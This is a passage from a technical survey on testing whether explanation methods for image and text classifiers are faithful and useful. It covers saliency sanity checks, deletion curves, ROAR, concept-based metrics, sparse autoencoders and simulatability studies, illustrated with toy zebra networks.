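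A graph of the units active on a single photograph can never show D's second negative link, because one of the link's two units is always off. On the zebra, v is off and the unit it could block is on, while on the deckchair v has switched that unit off. Attribution graphs normally leave out inactive features too, and Lindsey and colleagues mention that this makes it hard to explain why a model did not do something.

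Researchers could still find the link by reading the weights or comparing the two photographs. They could then test it on the zebra by forcing v to 1, which lowers D's score from 5 to 1. No unit in network A lowers the score when it switches on. Removing the horse shape alone also lowers D's score to 1, but the score stays at 5 if researchers hold v at 0 while removing the shape. The shape therefore affects D's score only through v.

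## Whether heatmaps and attributions are faithful

Researchers have no correct explanation of a real classifier to compare against, so they test heatmaps and attributions indirectly. They alter the network, the images or the training data and check whether the explanation behaves as a faithful one should. Each test depends on an assumption about how a faithful explanation would behave, and critics have disputed most of these assumptions. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes the alternative of using synthetic data whose relevant parts are known.

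### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that replaces a network's weights with random numbers. The weights hold what the network has learnt, so if a method draws nearly the same map after the replacement, the map can't show what the network learnt. Guided backpropagation fails this test. Some heatmaps also look much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness without using a network.

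Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively from the output downwards, and also each layer on its own. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. It averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The multiplication keeps the photograph's outlines visible, so a bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the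 original map fell to about 0 almost immediately.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. When the researchers randomised an Inception network, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of guided backpropagation, as measured by SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch.

They didn't test LIME or SHAP. LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the network's outputs, so their attributions will normally change when the outputs do, and passing would show little. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the attributions of DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of Deep SHAP, also change when the weights are randomised.

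Passing this test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. Grad-CAM passes, yet it produces the same map of the zebra for networks B, C and D. A method's maps can change when the weights are destroyed and still not distinguish a network that uses stripes from one that uses shape.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing a sanity check can be misleading too. Many test photographs contain one object in the centre and little else. Even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so a faithful method could draw similar maps for random and trained networks. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for the random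 network but only the espresso for the trained one.

So guided backpropagation does depend on the network to some extent. The evidence consists of example pictures, though, and doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph, for which a trained and a random network still produce maps that look alike. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against using the randomization test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would score very well, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Input gradients are noisy, which may partly explain their high scores.

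They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map has to stay partly the same. In the zebra example, every channel is 0 where the sky is, so no weights in the layers above could make Grad-CAM colour it. In ResNet-34, which has connections that copy activations past some layers, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so the network had changed less than the test assumes.

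Binder and colleagues got a very different ranking when they instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the input gradient and integrated gradients, as did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score backwards through the network as CRP does. Several of these researchers helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their point about noise holds regardless, and they don't dispute that a good method should respond to the weights.

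### Deletion and insertion curves

Tests that cover parts of the image assume that removing what the network relies on will change its output the most. For a deletion curve, evaluators remove parts from highest to lowest attribution and record the network's score after each removal. A low average score means they removed the important parts first. For an insertion curve, they start from an empty baseline and add the parts in the same order, so a high average is better.

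Take network D and the photograph of a brown horse beside a striped deckchair on grass. Grad-CAM gives the chair 4, the grass 1 and the horse 0, because a slight change in the horse shape has no effect. SHAP gives (2, 2, 1) for chair, horse and grass, and LIME puts them in the same order. The score starts at 5 for deletion and at 0 for insertion:

| Order of the parts | Scores during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
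|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM: chair, grass, horse | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 1, 5 | 2 |
| SHAP and LIME: chair, horse, grass | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 4, 5 | 3 |

Grad-CAM does better than SHAP and LIME on deletion but worse on insertion. It does better on deletion even though it assigns no importance to the horse, whose removal lowers D's score by 4 points. Once the chair has been removed, removing the horse has no further effect, and removing the grass lowers the score fastest. SHAP and LIME assign different values but get identical results because they rank the parts of the image in the same order, and the curves depend only on that order.

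On network A, Grad-CAM gives the chair and the horse 4 each, so all three methods tie. A and D return the same score for every masked version of this photograph, yet comparing the methods gives different results on the two networks.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) prove in *DeepFaith* that one set of attributions can be the best possible on ten measures at once, including deletion and insertion. But the proof assumes that some set of attributions matches the effects of every possible combination of removals as well as any set could. No such set exists for network D. Removing the horse alone lowers the score by 4 points and removing the grass alone lowers it by 1, so the horse needs the higher attribution. But removing the chair and the horse together lowers it by 4, while removing the chair and the grass lowers it by 5, so the grass needs the higher attribution. When parts interact, different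 measures can rank different attributions highest without any of them being wrong.

### Images unlike any in training

A deletion curve also doesn't show whether the score fell because the network lost information or because a photograph full of grey patches is unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information a classifier needs, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

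This objection also applies to LIME and Kernel SHAP, since they compute their attributions from masked images. A deletion test that masks images in the same way may favour them because it shares their artefacts. Filling gaps with a blurred copy of the image, as Binder and colleagues did, makes the result look more natural but doesn't guarantee that the network processes it normally. People can also deliberately build models that mislead perturbation-based explanations.

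### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the two causes. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the heatmaps.

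The new network is trained on images with grey pixels, so these pixels no longer disrupt its predictions. The researchers applied the test to three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting. Input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP.

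However, ROAR measures a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a perfectly faithful explanation of network B marks the stripes. In ordinary photographs, the horse's outline remains after the stripes are removed, so the new network can learn to use the outline instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, and the faithful explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can have this effect, and recommend removing several different amounts, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant parts are gone. That would reveal the redundancy, but it wouldn't show whether B had used the stripes or the outline.

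*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also use the positions of the removed pixels as a clue. For example, a grey area in the shape of a horse still suggests that the image showed a horse.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo found that blurring a heatmap can improve its ROAR score, even though blurring uses only the map itself and so cannot add information about the model. A heatmap scores better on ROAR when the retrained network is less accurate. A standard blur lowered that accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another filter that spreads out high values did so in 74. On ROAD, a later version of the test meant to fix some of its faults, the numbers were 78 and 76.

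This is probably because one large hole destroys more information than scattered dots. New networks still reached 71% accuracy on photographs of birds with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28% with a single random rectangle of the same total area removed.

Blurring had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. This casts doubt on a result in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), in which Grad-CAM and two methods the paper introduces did much better than the others on ROAR. Grad-CAM may have done well partly because it marks compact areas. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the maps are alongside ROAR scores, rather than giving up ROAR.

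### Ten measures at once

If every measure has its own bias, one response is to use many of them. Guo and colleagues compared 15 methods on image classifiers using ten measures, all of which alter the input and record what happens to the output. Their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet contain the same reversal as network D:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
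|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.088 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.164 | 0.435 |
| LIME | 0.169 | 0.562 |

The deletion measure ranks Grad-CAM first and LIME last, while the insertion measure ranks LIME first and Grad-CAM last. A paper that reported only one of them could support either ranking, depending on which measure it used.

Averaging a method's rank over all ten measures hides such conflicts, and the averages still depend on the classifier. A rank of 1 would be best and 15 worst:

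| Images and classifier | Grad-CAM | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, DeiT (a vision transformer) | 8.6 | 12.3 | 4.2 |
| Retinal scans, EfficientNet | 8.2 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| Retinal scans, ResNet-50 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 8.9 |

Kernel SHAP is by far the best of the three on one classifier of retinal scans and the worst on the other two. Some of this variation may be noise, because Guo and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten masks per image, while the LIME software defaults to 1,000. Ten masks are too few to estimate attributions for dozens of regions, so the table is a poor guide to how either method performs with enough masks. The paper also mistakenly repeats the numbers for EfficientNet on retinal scans in its detailed table for DeiT on ImageNet.

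DeepFaith, which the paper introduces, comes first in every image task. It is a network that learns to produce attributions. Guo and colleagues trained it on explanations from the other methods, after using the same ten measures to discard the worst ones. Part of the training also directly rewards attributions that match the effects of removal, which is what several of the measures test. Its high scores show that a network can learn to do well on these measures, but they are much weaker evidence that DeepFaith is more faithful in any other sense.

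Once trained, DeepFaith computes its map from the image without using the classifier. Randomising the classifier's weights would therefore not change the map, so DeepFaith would fail Adebayo and colleagues' test unless it were retrained.

### What people do when methods disagree

Users are more likely to notice that two or three explanation methods disagree than to run ten measures. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often ran into such disagreements.

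The researchers then defined ways to measure agreement. Most of them compare the k features that each method ranks highest:

- Feature agreement is the share of these features that both methods have in common.
- Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement requires it to count in the same direction, for or against the output.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.

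Two further measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. For the horse and deckchair in network D, Grad-CAM's top two regions are the chair and the grass, while SHAP's are the chair and the horse. They share one of the two regions, so their feature agreement is 1/2.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images, and found that the explanations often disagreed. When they showed practitioners conflicting explanations, most relied on a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

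Disagreement between two explanations doesn't prove that either is wrong. In network D, Grad-CAM correctly shows that a slight change to the horse has no effect, and SHAP correctly shows that removing the horse often does. Agreement doesn't prove that explanations are faithful either. With body and grass as the regions, LIME and SHAP agree perfectly on all four networks but can't distinguish any of the networks from the others. When explanations conflict, it is better to work out what each method measures than to rely on a favourite method.

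### An impossibility theorem

For some questions, certain attributions are no help however accurately someone computes them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their argument has four premises:

1. The method is additive, which the paper calls completeness.
2. The method is linear. If a model simply adds up one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
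3. The model could be any member of a rich class, whose functions can bend near the input without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU satisfy this.
4. The user sees only the attributions and wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether slightly more of a feature would raise or lower the score.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two premises. The conclusion is that no rule for answering such a question from the attributions can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule detects a behaviour 80% of the time when it is present, it will also report that behaviour at least 80% of the time for some models that lack it.

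A small example shows why. Suppose the stripe detector can return any value from 0 to 1, and compare two networks whose scores are

4s and 12s − 16·ReLU(s − 0.5).

Both networks score 0 without stripes and 4 at s = 1, so SHAP with a baseline of 0 attributes 4 to the stripes in both. But if the stripes fade to s = 0.9, the first network's score falls to 3.6 and the second's rises to 4.4. The attribution depends only on the scores at s = 0 and s = 1, so it doesn't show how the networks differ in between.

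People commonly use attributions to find out which change would help a rejected loan applicant, or whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore. A large positive attribution doesn't necessarily answer either question.

The theorem concerns the worst case. If the user already knows that the network is nearly linear between the baseline and the image, a positive attribution shows that more stripes would raise the score. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about the baseline itself. In both example networks, 4 is exactly how much the score drops when the stripes are removed. The theorem doesn't cover LIME and Grad-CAM because they are not additive, but this doesn't show that they answer such questions reliably.

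It also does not limit what someone can learn by running the model. A single run at s = 0.9 can distinguish the two networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model on inputs chosen to find that out, which can work better than a more elaborate attribution method.

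## Whether concept-based and multi-step explanations are faithful

Someone who explains a zebra score by stripes is claiming three things: that the activations contain a certain pattern, that "stripes" is the right name for it, and that the score depends on it. For network C's stripe detector, only the third claim is false. If someone gives the name "stripes" to a direction that combines stripes and shape, only the second claim is false, because C's score does depend on that direction through its shape component.

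Most tests check only one of these claims, and a good result on one of them is no evidence for the others.

### Concept completeness

Concept completeness is how much of the model's output someone could recover from the concepts alone. Yeh and colleagues measured it by accuracy on the correct labels. Kůr and colleagues compare with the model's own output instead, which suits a test of faithfulness better, because a faithful explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes too. They define three errors, each a root mean square difference over a chosen collection of inputs:

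- Reconstruction error (RE) is the distance between the original activations and those rebuilt from the concepts.
- Fidelity error (FE) is the change in the output when the rest of the network receives the rebuilt activations.
- Completeness error (CE) is the difference that remains when the best possible function, however complicated, computes the output from the concepts.

They prove that

CE ≤ FE ≤ L·RE.

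The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network is one way to compute the output from the concepts, and the best way does at least as well. The second assumes that the rest of the network is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that a change in the activations changes the output by at most L times as much. Weighted sums and ReLUs satisfy this, but over several layers the L that is easy to calculate may be far larger than necessary. If the rebuilt activations are exact, all three errors are 0 without any assumption about L.

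For network B, L is √(4² + 1²) = 4.12. Suppose the concepts rebuild a zebra's stripe activation as 0.9 instead of 1 and everything else correctly. On clear photographs of zebras, RE is then 0.1, FE is 0.4 and the limit is 0.41. CE is 0, because a function that gave the stripes slightly more weight would recover the score exactly. If the same error affected the shape, which B ignores, FE would also be 0, but the limit would still be 0.41.

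The limit was similarly loose for a ResNet-50. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer, and about a tenth of it before the network averages over locations. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the output, and errors at different locations partly cancelled out. When the researchers trained other functions to compute the output from the concepts, the fidelity error fell by at most about 9%.

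Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover what the concepts mean. For example, on clear zebra photographs, the combined stripes-and-shape concept and grass have a completeness error of 0 in all four networks, and renaming the combined concept would not change that error.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a method has found the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

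### How a complex surrogate can hide a bad explanation

Completeness allows any function to compute the output from the concepts, even one too complicated to expect a reader to work out. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) treats this function, the surrogate, as the calculation a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the output. A complex surrogate can make up for a bad explanation, which makes the explanation look better than it is.

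They criticise two earlier measures on these grounds. The measure used for ICE feeds the rebuilt activations through the network's last layer. The one used for ConceptSHAP relies on the network that ConceptSHAP adds, which had about a million weights in their experiment. Neither measure uses the importance values shown to the reader, so those values could be wrong without affecting the result. Both also check only one class per image, either the correct one or the top prediction.

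Their own measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), uses only a weighted sum. For class i, it predicts the score

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik p_ik,

where p_ik is the strength of concept k in the image and α_ik is its importance. The last layer of an ordinary classifier has the same form, apart from a constant. For example, if a class has weights (3, 4), one can write them as the direction (0.6, 0.8) with importance 5. Activations of (2, 1) then give a concept strength of 2 and a score of 10, which is also 3·2 + 4·1.

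SURF reports two errors across all classes. The score error is the average difference between the real and predicted class scores. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the network gives "zebra" 0.7 and "horse" 0.3, and the surrogate gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2, even though both predict "zebra".

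### The random-concept check

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures themselves on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, a collection of photographs. The perfect explanation used the last layer's own weights as concept directions and importances. They then made the importances random, and finally the directions too. A sound measure should get worse at each step. The table shows how often the surrogate chose the same class as the network:

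| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF's surrogate | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP's measure scored random concepts far higher than a perfect explanation. When its added network was trained with a different objective, the measure gave about 6% in all three cases, so it still did not distinguish between them. ICE's measure gave random directions lower scores, but it could not detect random importances because its calculation does not use importances.

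Even with SURF's surrogate, random importances hardly reduced agreement on the top class. But they raised the probability error from 0 to 0.862, so the surrogate got most of the output wrong. Agreement on the top class alone is therefore a poor test of faithfulness.

SURF had an advantage in this check, because the perfect explanation is constructed so that a weighted sum reproduces it. That explanation is also useless to a reader, because its only concept for "zebra" is the direction the network already uses for "zebra".

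### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven discovery methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. Three of them are new here. CDISCO finds directions by singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA. MCD lets a concept consist of several directions, and HU-MCD adds a segmentation model to make such concepts easier to recognise. The last row is the fully random explanation from the previous check:

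| Method | Probability error | Score error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| Random | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Four of them have a larger score error than an explanation made of random concepts.

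Part of this probably comes from treating the importances as weights in a sum, although some were not designed for that. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. For network B they are 0.94 for stripes and 0.06 for grass, so SURF would predict a zebra score of 1 instead of 5 unless someone rescaled them. The explanation would still identify the right concepts in the right order, but a reader couldn't work out the score from those indices alone either.

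Kumar and Ahuja give another reason for the large errors. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF requires a score for every class on every image, so it has to apply the concepts for "bus" to a photograph of a zebra, for example.

The ranking also changes with the task. On a network that predicts face attributes, MCD had a lower score error than the SAE (2.83 compared with 3.16) and reproduced more of the attributes (96.6% compared with 81.9%). Adding concepts helped MCD and HU-MCD up to a point, but CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP either hardly improved or got worse.

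SURF works only at the final layer, where the score is a weighted sum. One layer earlier, the best weighted sum for networks A and D is 2s + 2h + g − 1, which is off by one point on all eight combinations of the detectors. A large error at that earlier layer would not show that the concepts were wrong. The sum is exact at the final layer, but stripes are no longer one of its terms.

### Whether the names depend on the labelled images

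The concept names in an explanation usually come from a collection of labelled images, called the probe data. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of collection matters in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). They explained the same ResNet-18 scene classifier once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of the Broden dataset.

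Network dissection labelled 123 units with both ADE20K and Pascal, and 60 of them got very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers found that the label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which suggests that most of these units were not simply responding to both concepts.

TCAV's directions depended even more on the collection of probe images. For 32 concepts, the two CAVs for the same concept, one from each collection, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular. Yet each detected its concept well in its own collection, with average AUCs of 92% and 88%. More than one direction can therefore detect a concept accurately, and the derivative of a class score along one is weak evidence of the derivative along another. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect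 that differences between the collections cause this. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. They recommend using probe images similar to those the network was trained on.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain. They trained linear classifiers on a network's activations and measured average precision, adjusted so that rare and common labels are comparable. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. One explanation of "bathroom" listed toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to learn than "bathroom".

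Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This is a sensible warning but too strict as a rule, because a concept the network has already used can be hard to find in a late layer. Network A, for example, uses stripes, but its last units encode only "zebra" and "grass", so no classifier trained on those units could tell a striped deckchair on grass from grass alone.

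### Whether the concept is in the image

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) checked concepts against photographs of 200 bird species with 112 annotated properties. It tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which measure an image's activations along a set of CAVs and train a new linear classifier on the results. A concept's contribution to a prediction is its measured strength multiplied by its weight for the class.

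The concept with the largest contribution was present in only 49.3% of the test images, or 55.4% of those classified correctly. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top five concepts included both "white throat" and "black throat". When concepts were ranked by strength alone, the top one was present 84.3% of the time. The CAVs were therefore fairly good at detecting concepts, and most of the absent concepts appeared in the explanations because of the weights.

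This explanation may still be faithful. A negative strength multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so the classifier may correctly count the absence of a white throat as evidence for a redstart. The explanation would still be misleading, because it lists "white throat" rather than the absence of one.

The second test checked whether each concept's map highlighted the right body part. The researchers drew the maps by weighting the last layer's channels by the CAV, then checked whether the centre of the body part lay in the most active twelfth of the image. It did for only 13.3% of the top-ranked concepts, compared with about 8% for an area chosen at random. When they used the most active half of the image, the figure was 59.0%, compared with about 50% at random.

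These results are poor for anyone who wants to show users where a concept is, but they are weaker evidence that the concepts are wrong. Maps from the last layer are as imprecise here as in Grad-CAM, so the detector for "grey leg" may respond to a leg and still be active across the whole bird.

### Testing sparse autoencoders

Researchers have tried to automate such checks for SAEs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches each annotated property to a group of up to three features. This allows for properties such as "striped belly" being split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

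A match may still be a coincidence, because properties often occur together. The researchers therefore used an image generator to edit one property of a photograph, such as changing a bird's belly from solid to striped, and checked the edits with a classifier and by eye. If the features for "striped" switched on in 60% of these pairs of original and edited images and those for "solid" switched off in 30%, the score would be 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

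This score fell to nearly 0 for an untrained SAE and for random activations, as it should. Some existing measures failed that check. One of them, the similarity between images that activate the same feature, hardly changed.

Larger SAEs sometimes matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. With TopK SAEs trained on bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries. Their test gives evidence that a concept is present and correctly named, but it doesn't involve a classifier's decision, so a feature could pass without affecting any class score.

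Testing against an untrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) is different from testing against an SAE trained on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which highlighted words had activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

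The descriptions of the random networks' features may still be accurate, because a random network passes on much of the structure of its input, and an SAE can find a feature for a single word there. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A high score therefore shows that a description fits its feature, but not that the network learnt the feature in training.

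Korznikov and colleagues report a similar problem with random baselines for the SAE itself. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. On a test that edits the features and checks the effect, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that features found in one training run but not in another are often easy to interpret, so a convincing name doesn't show that a feature would appear in another run.

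### Whether the output depends on the concept

Testing dependence requires pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, and a known rule for what else should change with it. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, build such pairs for text. They first write down a causal model, in which a formula computes each concept from the concepts that influence it and some random noise. In their model of job applications, for instance, gender influences education and work experience. The procedure is then:

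1. Draw values for all the concepts, and have GPT-4o write a text that expresses them. It also receives a made-up author and a template, and its settings leave nothing to chance.
2. Change one concept, such as gender, and recompute the concepts that depend on it. Keep the noise, author and template as they were.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values.
4. Run the model being explained on both texts. The difference between its outputs is the reference effect, which the explanation should match.

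The researchers did this for job applications, posts about symptoms and interviews with nurses about violence at work. They tested eight explanation methods on five models, measuring error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance is 0 for a perfect match. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly ranks two changes by the size of their effect on a class's probability, so guessing would give about 0.5.

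The best method matched each text with the most similar existing text that had the other value of the concept, using a network trained on the same task to measure similarity, and compared the model's outputs on the two. Its average error was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness was 0.74. Asking a language model to rewrite the text gave an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, which is no better than guessing the order. Rewriting had done better than matching on an earlier dataset, where people had written the altered texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person would edit a text, which is different from following the causal model.

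They also tested a combination of TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which ranks concepts for a model as a whole. For one model that predicts violence against nurses, gender, department and age had the largest effects, but the combination chose gender, race and seniority, so it found only one of the top three. It also found only one of the top three for a model that predicts diseases.

The reference effect includes everything that changes along with the concept. A model that never used gender but did use education would still show an effect of gender, because the second text describes a different education. Testing whether the model uses gender directly would require keeping education and work experience fixed. Similarly, in the zebra example, if a causal model made stripes depend on the horse shape, changing the shape without keeping the stripes fixed would change network B's score, although B ignores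 shape.

*LIBERTy* covers only generated texts, but Klotz and colleagues' edited photographs could serve the same purpose for images. The difference between a classifier's class scores for the two versions of a bird photograph would give the reference effect of a striped belly.

### Testing the intermediate steps

Each link in a multi-step explanation is a further claim that changing one concept inside the network changes the next one as stated. None of the tests above checks this, so the links may be wrong even if every concept is present, correctly named and important for the output.

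Researchers can test a multi-step explanation by changing the earlier concept in the activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Texas features. If the explanation is faithful, the later concept should change in the stated direction and by roughly the stated amount. An equally large change to a concept that the explanation does not link to the later concept should have little effect on it.

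This is not always enough. Suppose someone explains both A and D by saying that stripes and a horse shape directly switch on a "zebra" unit. That is correct for A, but in D the shape acts through the blocking unit v. On the zebra photograph, changing the shape has these effects on the zebra unit, which starts at 1:

| Change | Zebra unit in A | Zebra unit in D |
|---|---|---|
| Shape set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
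| Shape set to 0, all other earlier units held fixed | 0 | 1 |
| Shape set to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The explanation passes the simple test in the first row for both networks but fails the stricter test in the second row for D. Researchers who don't know about v could find it by recording every unit that changes when they remove the shape.

The last row shows that a link also needs a stated range, since half a shape is enough to keep D's blocking unit off. Setting a concept to an arbitrary value can produce activations that the network never normally has. It is safer to copy the value from a real image that lacks the concept, for example by using the shape activation from the striped deckchair.

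The explanation must also specify which images it covers. On a photograph of only grass, setting the shape to 1 switches off v in D, but the zebra unit stays at 0 because there are no stripes for v to block. A test on that photograph alone would wrongly suggest that v has no link to the zebra unit.

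## Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. Asking people which explanation they prefer doesn't show whether it helps them, because they can like an explanation without learning from it. Online workers, for instance, judged Grad-CAM's maps more focused than HiResCAM's exact ones. In Grad-CAM's original study, people rated how reliable a network seemed, but the researchers didn't test whether people understood it.

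Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people preferred concept-based explanations because they resemble human reasoning. But people would find this resemblance just as attractive if the network did not use the concepts. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, warns that an experiment with unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect.

### Predicting the model

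A better test is whether people can predict what the model will do, which is called simulatability. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured it as follows:

1. Show each participant five images with the model's predictions. One group also sees explanations, and another group sees none.
2. Show seven new images without explanations, and ask what the model will predict for each.
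3. Repeat both steps twice with other images.
4. Divide the average accuracy of the group with explanations by that of the group without. The result is called Utility, and a value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

Suppose network B labels an image a zebra if its score is above 3, and the test images show a zebra, a striped deckchair and a brown horse. People who had seen B's predictions only for zebras and empty grass might assume that it needs a whole zebra. They would predict B's output correctly for two of the three images, missing the deckchair. People who had also read that stripes contribute 4 points could get all three right, for a Utility of 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5. Grad-CAM's map of the zebra would be less help, because networks C and D have the same map.

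The test images come without explanations because an explanation could give the prediction away. A third group saw heatmaps computed from the photographs alone, without the model, in case any coloured map makes people pay more attention.

### Heatmaps on three tasks

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 online participants and analysed the answers of 723 after screening, about 30 for each condition in each task. The first task used a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confuses. In the first and third tasks, the model was wrong on half of the images, so recognising the animals was not enough to predict its output.

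The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of several noisy copies of the image.

| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
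| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
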